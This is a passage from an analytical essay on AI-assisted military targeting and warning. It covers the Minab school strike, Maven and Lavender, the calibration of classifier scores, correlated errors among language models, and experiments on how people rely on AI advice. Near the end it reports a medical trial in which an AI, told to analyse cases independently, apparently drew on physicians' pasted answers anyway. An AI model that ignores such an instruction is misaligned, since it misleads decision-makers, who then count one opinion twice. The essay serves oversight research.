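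Biddle (2026) emphasises in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the error happened under direct human supervision. People also caught it by going back to the intelligence behind the report. A well-written report with a single wrong fact has none of the oddities that exposed the false missile counts of June 1980. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

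### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites the UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

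The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separated the two by 2016. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the school became a target because older data from the Defense Intelligence Agency still showed the building as part of the base.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the record. The target came from the database, so a reviewer who checked it against the database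 would have found that the two agreed. More reviewers would not have corrected the error if they had all used the same record.

AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school is disputed. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests possible targets and helps to choose weapons. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the site was probably on a list people had compiled over decades. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, which AI might well have found.

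Later reports gave Maven a larger role. According to Erfan (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline of Erfan's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

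These accounts can be reconciled, since people could have put the wrong label in the database and Maven could then have recommended the site because of that label. The important question is whether people checked less carefully because the recommendation came from Maven. American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and it remains unclear whether anyone carried out vetting for the strikes on Iran.

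The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes the military has since made to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

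The open-source information may be the most useful change, because it doesn't come from the faulty database. According to Reuters, even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But Maven still can't correct the official database by itself, so a wrong label can remain for the next planner to use. And if reviewers come to expect one of the new flags whenever something is wrong, they may check unflagged targets less carefully, just as the students in the alarm experiments checked less carefully when their warning light was green.

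### Lavender

The Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to identify members of Hamas as possible targets. Keating recounts a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that in the early days of the war soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes two human steps, in which analysts decided whether an object qualified as a target and a more senior intelligence officer could then confirm the strike. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a process can formally include two approvals but involve little scrutiny.

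An error rate of 10% could mean that 1 in 10 of the people on the list did not belong there, which would make the list's positive predictive value 90%. It could also mean that the system wrongly marked 1 in 10 of the people who were not in Hamas, in which case most of the list could have been wrong. For example, if the system screened 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 were members, and correctly marked 90% of the members, it would list 1,800 members and 9,800 others, so 84% of the entries would be errors. Keating's wording, like that of most short accounts of the figure, fits both readings.

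In the "rubber stamp" account, the fault lies mainly with people who approved the machine's choices too easily. In another account, commanders set the confidence level required to accept a name as a target. If they did, they in effect chose the list's error rate, and an officer who approved a doubtful name may have been following the organisation's standard rather than trusting the machine too much. Both accounts could be true. Commanders could have accepted a 10% error rate while officers failed to look for the errors, in which case human approval would have removed almost none of them.

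### Trust, rules and volume

The amount of evidence needed for a strike can therefore fall even if no one trusts the machine more. In the ship case, one analyst apparently trusted a chatbot's answer too readily. If commanders in Gaza chose a lower confidence level, their rule lowered the threshold for every officer under them, however sceptical.

Rules also changed in the United States before the war with Iran. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, who said that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. In 2025 it also ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks to them before an attack. The first two changes do not concern how much evidence each strike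 needs, but they allow attacks that would once have needed a more senior officer's approval or been outside the rules. Ending the programme removed a source of evidence against striking.

The number of targets can lower the threshold too. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. These averages don't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams worked at once and planners had prepared some targets long before. But if each of 1,000 targets needed two hours of checking that day, the work would fill 250 eight-hour shifts.

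Suppose that 50 entries on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and that a careful review catches 80% of errors. If staff can review the whole list, 10 errors remain. If they have time for only 300 entries and approve the rest unread, they catch about 12 errors and 38 remain. They are equally skilled and sceptical in both cases, but in the second they approve 700 targets on the machine's suggestion alone. More strikes will also produce more mistakes, even if every check stays equally good.

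Admiral Cooper said during the war that AI did in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). Both statements can be true even if the human contributes very little. Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) thought that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

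Each cause needs a different remedy. Training analysts to question a chatbot could help with misplaced trust, but it would not change a confidence level set by their commanders or give overloaded reviewers more time. Overload calls for more staff or fewer strikes. Investigators could look for overload in the system's logs by comparing reviewers' rejection rates on busy and quiet days. A lower rate on busy days would suggest overload, if the targets were of similar quality. If reviewers had plenty of time and were free to reject targets but still approved obvious errors, misplaced trust would be the more likely explanation.

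*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of the early use of Maven in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased when the American military introduced AI to its targeting, and found no evidence that the system reduced harm. This counts against the claim that AI necessarily makes strikes safer, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes or the rules for approving them could have changed at the same time, and casualty figures alone can't separate the effects of those changes from Maven's.

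### Bad intelligence before AI

One objection is that militaries acted on bad intelligence long before they had AI. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old. Minab also supports this objection, because the outdated record and the unread note were failures of people and databases.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a programme on wargames and crisis simulation at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." She described a bad officer as one who doesn't tell colleagues how uncertain the data is and may never ask where it came from. But she said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing much less about where the data came from.

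Schneider's answer fits the ship case well. The analyst could get a conclusion and a finished report without working through the sources, and the people who received the report could not tell that the analyst had skipped that work. But Schneider's answer is a judgement from experience, and nobody has published a comparison of how often intelligence reports are wrong with and without AI. Such a comparison could show that AI makes errors more common or less common. The software that produced a false claim about the ship's cargo might have found the school in Minab if someone had asked it to look for evidence that the target was wrong.

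## What calibrated confidence requires and whether it helps

A probability attached to the report on the Chinese ship might have made commanders more careful, but only if it matched how often such claims prove true. To check a classifier's probabilities, testers group its past outputs by stated probability and calculate the share of real threats in each group. A reliability diagram plots this share on the vertical axis against the stated probability on the horizontal axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal show that the classifier overstates the danger.

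The Brier score condenses a classifier's performance into one number. For each track, testers take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a threat and 0 for a harmless track, and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. It mixes two qualities that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) measures separately. Calibration error is the gap between stated and actual frequencies, and resolution is how well the scores separate the two kinds of case. With p as the base rate, the relation is

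Brier score = calibration error − resolution + p(1 − p)

Suppose the makers of the classifier in the earlier examples tested it, with its 95% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, on exercises where half the tracks were threats. Its alarms there were right 95% of the time, so the makers gave every alarm a score of 95% and every silence 5%.

| Setting | Real threats among tracks scored 95% | Real threats among tracks scored 5% | Brier score | Brier score from always stating the base rate |
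|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise (1 in 2) | 95% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Standoff (1 in 5) | 83% | 1.3% | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
| Quiet border (1 in 1,000) | 1.9% | 0.005% | 0.0475 | 0.001 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in the exercise, but on the quiet border only 1.9% of the tracks scored "95%" are threats. The Brier score stays at 0.0475 because the machine still labels 95% of tracks correctly, so the problem shows up only in the last column. On the border, a machine that gave every track a score of 0.1% would have a Brier score of 0.001, nearly 50 times better, although it could never pick out a threat. Correcting the original machine's scores would bring its Brier score down to 0.00098, which is barely better than 0.001. Testers who work with rare threats therefore need to examine the alarms separately instead of relying on an average over all tracks.

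### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the proportion of threats has changed, the correction is simple:

corrected odds = stated odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds were 1 to 1 in the exercise, and a score of 95% is odds of 19 to 1. On the quiet border the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 19 to 999, a probability of 1.9%.

The user needs the old prior as well as the new one. If developers had tuned another classifier on exercises where 1 track in 10 was a threat, its 95% would reflect much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 171. On the quiet border, that 95% would mean about a 15% chance of a threat. A user who sees only "95%" can't tell these two classifiers apart.

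In a crisis, the new prior should come from people who don't depend on the classifier. The classifier's makers finished their work before the crisis began, and an operator with a minute to decide has no time to estimate a base rate. The estimate should probably come from the intelligence staff of the commander responsible for the area, who could set a range for the prior for each route and type of track and revise it as events change. They would have to exclude the classifier's recent alarms, or those alarms would count twice. Everyone from the operator to the political leader should then use the same range, so that nobody adjusts again for tension that the range already reflects.

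The range will still be partly a guess. If the staff think that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 tracks are threats, a score of 95% from the exercise means the chance of a real threat is anywhere from 1.9% to 50%. But colleagues can challenge a written range, which they couldn't do with the expectation of attack built into NORAD's procedure.

### Why testers can hardly verify scores for rare events

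Suppose testers show a classifier n harmless tracks and it never raises an alarm. If its true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance 5%, which for large n is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A post that sees 100 tracks a day would then get a false alarm every three or four days. Testers would need about 110,000 clean trials to show that the post should expect no more than one a year. The trials would also have to be independent, and a thousand passes by the same few airliners in the same weather would be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent trials.

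This uncertainty also affects how likely an alarm is to be real. If the classifier has a 95% hit rate and has passed 1,000 clean trials, the chance that an alarm on the quiet border is real could be nearly 100% or only 24%.

Confidence is even harder to calibrate in nuclear warning. To confirm that a certain kind of event signals an attack less than once in 10,000 times, a warning centre would have to observe about 30,000 such events without an attack. At the 1979 rate of 78 possible threats a year, that would take nearly 400 years.

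An enemy can also make the test results obsolete. Suppose an attacker learns what the classifier looks for and disguises enough missiles to cut its hit rate from 95% to 50%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 19 to 10, so alarms remain useful. But the absence of an alarm is now much weaker evidence of safety, because it divides the odds of a threat by about 2 instead of 19. Operators who trust the old figures will be too reassured when no alarm sounds. The attacker could also send decoys that set off alarms until the operators stop responding or run short of interceptors.

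A system's calibration holds only for cases like those it was tested on. Conditions can change without anyone intending it, as in 1983, when sunlight struck clouds at an unusual angle. Many classifiers must divide all their probability among a fixed set of categories, so they can give a high score to an object unlike anything in their training data.

### Graded alarms

A calibrated score is useful only if people make better decisions with it. Graded alarms, which have more than two levels, were an early way to show strength of evidence. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz studied one in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while checking four numbers for a signal, and an automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The graded alarm could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. The study had only four participants,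 so it was more a demonstration than a test.

Psychologists in Berlin later tested graded alarms in the simulated chemical plant from the cry-wolf experiments. In one experiment with 60 people, a plain alarm showed red for every suspect container. The graded version showed red for 16 containers in every 100 and amber for another 52, and 14 of the 16 red alarms were real. People who couldn't check the containers acted on 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings, compared with about two thirds of plain alarms, and they made fewer wrong decisions with the graded version. When people could check, the graded alarm didn't reduce errors, but it saved time because they checked only 37% of the red alarms, though they checked nearly all the amber warnings. They also got more of their other work done.

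In another experiment in the same plant, also with 60 people, participants missed fewer faults with a plain alarm set to a strict threshold than with graded alarms or a plain alarm set to a loose one. The strict alarm itself missed more faults than the loose alarm, but 69% of its warnings were real, compared with 43% for the loose alarm. People acted on nearly all of the strict alarm's warnings and ignored many of the loose alarm's. Most people with a four-level alarm ignored its lowest level, so it worked much like the strict alarm.

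But these participants had no evidence of their own. An operator who can recognise some false alarms may still do better with a loose threshold, as the calculations for the quiet border showed. The result may also not hold where threats are rare, because nearly a third of the containers were faulty.

### Confidence displays

A percentage gives more information than a colour, but people may not use it. Bartlett and McCarley's participants, for example, ignored the number beside the aid's answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. On their own, the participants were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75%. Some participants also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

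Participants who saw the AI's confidence figure followed its advice more often when the figure was above 80%. The others followed it about equally often at every confidence level. But seeing the figure didn't make final decisions more accurate. The cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people, who did worse than the AI at every confidence level, so their own judgment was not a better alternative when its confidence was low. An air-defence crew would have the same problem if jamming affected both the classifier and the crew's own displays. However, with only nine people in each version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

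People also underuse machines they know to be accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. Explanations did not raise their accuracy. Douer and Meyer (2019) similarly found in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that people who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a much better machine.

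High confidence can seem to make people resist an AI's judgment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written statements were lies after seeing an AI's verdict on a sliding scale. The surer the AI was that a statement was a lie, the further people's ratings were from the AI's. This may be partly arithmetic, since averaging an extreme rating with a moderate view of one's own gives a result far from the extreme. But the gap did not grow in the same way when the AI was sure that a statement was true, so people seem to have resisted accusations in particular.

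The more accurate of the two AIs in this experiment ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement 90% of the time. People who used it did so only 76% of the time. However, the researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so the experiment can't show how people respond to calibrated ones.

People can learn to correct for a machine's miscalibrated confidence if they find out when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence alone whether its answer was right, and gave them feedback after each of 50 trials. People with an overconfident AI were right 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten, about as often as those whose AI was not overconfident. When higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. Calibration therefore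 matters most where feedback is missing, and a missile-warning crew may never get feedback on a real attack.

The best-calibrated scores may also not be the best ones for training. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images of blood cells showed cancer, then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original confidence scores, which understated its accuracy, another saw well-calibrated scores, and the third saw only its answers. When everyone later worked without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated, with an average calibration error of about 0.04 instead of 0.06. The novices had begun by giving far too many extreme probabilities, and the cautious scores seem to have partly corrected this. All three groups improved about equally in accuracy. The result is relevant to training operators, but it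 doesn't show which scores they should see during a real alert.

Simulations suggest much larger benefits than any of these experiments with people. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) simulated analysts sorting alerts about possible cyberattacks. In the baseline, the analysts escalated any alert with a raw score of at least 50%. In the new design, they used calibrated scores and a threshold of 9.1%, which is optimal if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. With one of the two classifiers, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007.

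The simulation changed the threshold and the calibration at the same time, and lowering the threshold that far would probably have prevented many of the misses without any calibration. The simulation also assumed that analysts follow the rule exactly, which the experiments with people give reason to doubt.

### When a calibrated score misleads

A score that is calibrated over all tracks can be wrong for the tracks an operator feels unsure about. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that a perfectly calibrated score can make the best decisions impossible for anyone who treats higher confidence, their own or the machine's, as a stronger reason to act.

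An invented example shows how. Suppose 400 tracks fall equally into four groups:

| | Classifier's score is 40% | Classifier's score is 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Operator is unsure | 60 of 100 are threats | 40 of 100 are threats |
| Operator is suspicious | 20 of 100 are threats | 90 of 100 are threats |

Both scores are calibrated, since 80 of the 200 tracks scored 40% are threats and 130 of the 200 tracks scored 65% are threats. The operator's suspicion is also slightly informative. But when the operator is unsure, the higher score indicates less danger. This could happen if low-flying missiles looked harmless to both the classifier and the operator, while returning friendly jets with broken IFF received high scores. If firing on a harmless track is as bad as missing a threat, the best policy is to fire on the groups in which 60% and 90% of tracks are threats, which produces 110 errors. An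 operator who always treats a higher score as a stronger reason to fire will make at least 130.

To fix this, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The unsure operator (top row) would then see 60% and 40%, and the suspicious operator (bottom row) would see 20% and 90%. Firing whenever the score is above 50% would give the best result. They call a score aligned if the chance of a threat never falls as the person's and the machine's confidence rise.

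To test the idea, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people on four tasks. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone on only one task, identifying cities from photographs, which was also the task where alignment was closest. But the tasks differed in other ways too, and the researchers advise caution about the result.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a later experiment by the same researchers, with 703 people. Each person saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, with help from a perfectly calibrated AI. When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But the researchers had varied alignment by changing which cards people saw, so the groups also had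 different evidence. When they instead kept the cards the same and realigned the AI's scores, as a designer could in practice, people chose the best colour only about 2 percentage points more often.

Alignment may also make a machine easier to learn. An operator with four levels of confidence and a machine with ten possible scores produce 40 combinations, and the operator may have to learn what each one means. With aligned scores, the operator needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that the difficulty of learning then no longer grows with the number of possible scores, assuming the operator learns the right answer after every decision.

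In military warning, the main obstacle is getting enough data. Realigning the scores in the card game took data from another 302 people. An air-defence force would have to record each operator's confidence before the score appeared, and collect enough real threats at every confidence level. It could gather data in exercises, but operators' confidence may mean something different in a war.

### Confidence from language models

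A language model can express confidence through the probability it computes for each possible next piece of text, or by writing a figure such as 95% in its answer. Neither is necessarily the probability that a claim is true. The computed probability measures how likely a particular wording is, and the model may divide its probability among several wordings of the same claim. The model generates the written figure in the same way as it generates the claim.

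Li and Steyvers describe neural networks and language models as particularly prone to overconfidence, but the work they cite dates from 2017 to 2023. That work can't show how well the much more capable models of late 2026 state their confidence, especially when they write about classified intelligence.

An intelligence service could test its own model on claims from old reports that analysts have since confirmed or refuted, and plot the results in a reliability diagram. It would need to choose reports that weren't in the model's training data and repeat the test after each update. The base-rate problem would arise again, because the claims that analysts settle may be true more or less often than those that reach a commander in a crisis.

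### What a classifier should report

A classifier that advises people in a crisis should report the strength of its own evidence separately from the prior. For one track, the display might show:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier's evidence | 19 times as likely from a threat as from a harmless track (range 10 to 30) |
| Prior from the intelligence staff | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 |
| Combined chance of a threat | Between 1% and 61% |
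| Similarity to the test data | Speed and altitude within tested limits; never tested under this type of jamming |

The range for the evidence should reflect how many trials the testers ran, so that 1,000 trials without an error aren't treated as certainty. A commander may find a result of 1% to 61% frustrating, but the display also shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the prior. With the prior fixed at 1 in 1,000, the range would be only 1% to 3%. Better information about what is flying in the area would therefore help this commander more than a better classifier would.

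The line about test data matters because the range accounts only for errors that testing could reveal. Some users may pay attention to it, since the West Point cadets gave more weight to advisers with a record of extensive testing.

If a track is too unlike the test data, the classifier should abstain, meaning it gives no score. Corvelo Benz and colleagues describe a related method, selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer when its confidence is low. Here the classifier needs a separate check on how unusual the track is, as well as one for low confidence, because it can be very confident about a kind of object that is new to it. Testers must set the limit for that separate check before a crisis. If the limit is too strict, the classifier will abstain so often that the crew stops consulting it. An enemy could also make it abstain by flying in unusual ways.

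The crew also needs a standing instruction for when the classifier abstains, such as to check a second sensor or call the command centre. The display must clearly show the abstention, because a crew that sees no alarm may assume there is no threat.

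## Showing decision-makers where the evidence disagrees

A single combined probability of a threat does not show whether the sources behind it agree. Suppose two sensors monitor the same track, each with a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If their errors are independent and both alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.95²/0.05², or 361. If one alarms and the other does not, the ratio is (0.95 × 0.05)/(0.05 × 0.95), or 1, which leaves the probability of a threat where it was before either sensor reported.

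Now suppose the sensors share some errors, so that both sound an alarm together for 92% of threats and 2.5% of harmless tracks. Each sensor alone is as accurate as before, but two alarms together have a likelihood ratio of only about 37.

| Output | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a threat, quiet border (1 in 1,000) | Chance of a threat, standoff (1 in 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alarms, no second sensor | 19 | 1.9% | 83% |
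| Both alarm, independent errors | 361 | 27% | 99% |
| Both alarm, some shared errors | 37 | 3.6% | 90% |
| One alarms, one silent, independent errors | 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| One alarms, one silent, some shared errors | 1.2 | 0.12% | 23% |

A merged score hides this. A crew in the standoff that sees only "20%" can't tell whether neither sensor has looked at the track yet or one has alarmed while the other stayed silent. In the second case one sensor is certainly wrong, and the crew may be able to find out which by asking a single question, but the 20% gives them no reason to ask. If the silent sensor was blind in that direction, its silence isn't evidence and the chance rises to 83%. If the alarm was test data, the other sensor's silence is the only evidence left and the chance falls to 1.3%.

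### Several AI models are not several witnesses

For a written assessment, the easiest second source is another language model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how much agreement between models is worth as evidence by having them choose the better of two answers in cases where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But pairs of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two threat classifiers had 5% error rates and the same correlation between their errors, an alarm from both would have a likelihood ratio of about 32, lower than the 37 in the table.

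A common summary of this loss is the effective number of judges,

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to a panel that checked labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
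|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli, models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. The *SynthAVE* panel still did better than any of its members. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. When all nine of its models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

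In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98%. A display of each model's answer could have shown correct minority answers that were lost in the vote.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models doesn't solve the problem. The problem looks worse in forecasting, which is closer to warning. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events. Part of that correlation comes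 from surprises that no forecaster could have foreseen, which make all forecasters wrong together. But all three models also overestimated the chance that the events would happen, and in a warning centre, alarms caused by that shared bias would look independent.

A buyer can look for models that fail differently. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number, but the three best models alone were right more often than all eleven together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much two models' answers had in common by compressing them together. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Pairs whose answers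 differed more in meaning did not show a similar drop in shared errors.

Showing where models disagree does not help if they all rely on the same faulty report. A warning centre should therefore test its sources together on past cases where the truth is known and record how often they are wrong at the same time, because this affects how strongly their agreement counts as evidence.

### Recording a judgement before the advice

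The operator's own judgment can also serve as independent evidence, but only if the operator forms it before seeing the system's label. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which probably encouraged trust.

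One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who judged legal cases before receiving wrong AI advice kept closer to the testimony than people who judged afterwards. This result was almost bound to happen, since advice can't affect a judgement made before it arrives. A harder test is whether answering first improves the final decision.

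Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran that test with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The first group diagnosed each case alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis and a synthesis of where the two agreed and disagreed. The second group could use the AI from the beginning. The first group scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the synthesis. The second group scored 85%, and the 3-point difference could be due to chance. Counting only the final diagnosis and next steps, the second group scored about 9 points higher. Recording a judgement first therefore didn't improve results here, but the AI scored 87% by itself, so the physicians had few bad suggestions to guard against.

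The trial also exposed a fault that could easily recur in a military system. Physicians pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. Transcripts suggested that it drew on them anyway. An AI that has seen the operator's guess may repeat it, and the commander would then count one opinion twice. The system should withhold the operator's answer from the AI until the AI has completed its assessment.

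First judgements can also be hard to change. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they saw the summaries first, and often had no effect once people had read the reviews themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that when the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, each extra point of confidence in that answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, whether or not the AI was right. That analysis covered only 27 people.

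The strongest reason for operators to record a judgement before seeing the machine's label is that it gives the commander two separate readings. Holbrook and colleagues found that a machine's agreement can raise an operator's confidence, and this can't affect a judgement recorded before the label appears.

### Second opinions

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, some participants always saw a second opinion. They followed the AI less both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy didn't improve. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

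The poor quality of some second opinions explains much of this. Some came from people who agreed with the AI on only about 6 of the 20 reviews, so each could have been right on 11 at most. Most of their disagreements with the AI were mistakes, and a second source this poor mainly makes people doubt good advice.

In a third experiment, 336 participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed wrong advice less often without rejecting more of the good advice, but only when the second source usually agreed with the AI. This comparison is weaker than those in the first two experiments because participants chose whether to ask.

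In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made a prediction, saw advice from a panel of one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time. On two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with three AIs than with one, by 3 or 4 points. Five AIs brought no further improvement. The percentages below are for people whose first answer differed from the majority of a three-AI panel.

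| Task | Kept a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept it when two of three were wrong | Switched when all three were right | Switched when two of three were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much less willing to change their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Some of this reluctance is justified, because if the AIs were independent, a two-to-one majority would have a likelihood ratio of 2.3, the same as one AI alone, while three in agreement would have a ratio of about 13. A three-to-two split would also have a ratio of 2.3, and in the experiment it did not improve accuracy and lowered confidence on two of the tasks.

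### An AI that argues the opposite case

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to attack the favoured view. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), which extends the idea to designers, cites research in which people in this role struggled to argue points they didn't believe and produced superficial objections. An AI can object without risking working relationships. The paper also cites an experiment in which a language model challenged groups that were predicting risks and improved their decisions under some conditions.

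The benefit may be partly social. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said of an AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another junior member thought the group would do better to save its energy if the outcome would be the same either way. These interview comments are weak evidence of whether decisions improved, but an ensign who doubts a cruiser captain has the first speaker's problem of being junior and alone in disagreeing.

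If an AI objects to every alarm with equal fluency, its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. It is useful for the specific facts it finds, such as a flight schedule or a launch notice. The display should therefore label it as an assigned opponent and exclude it from any count of sources. It may also be better to use it selectively. *Adjust for Trust* (Swaroop et al., 2025) starts from the hypothesis that people accept wrong advice most readily when their trust is already high, which would be the time to show them reasons the AI advising them may be mistaken.

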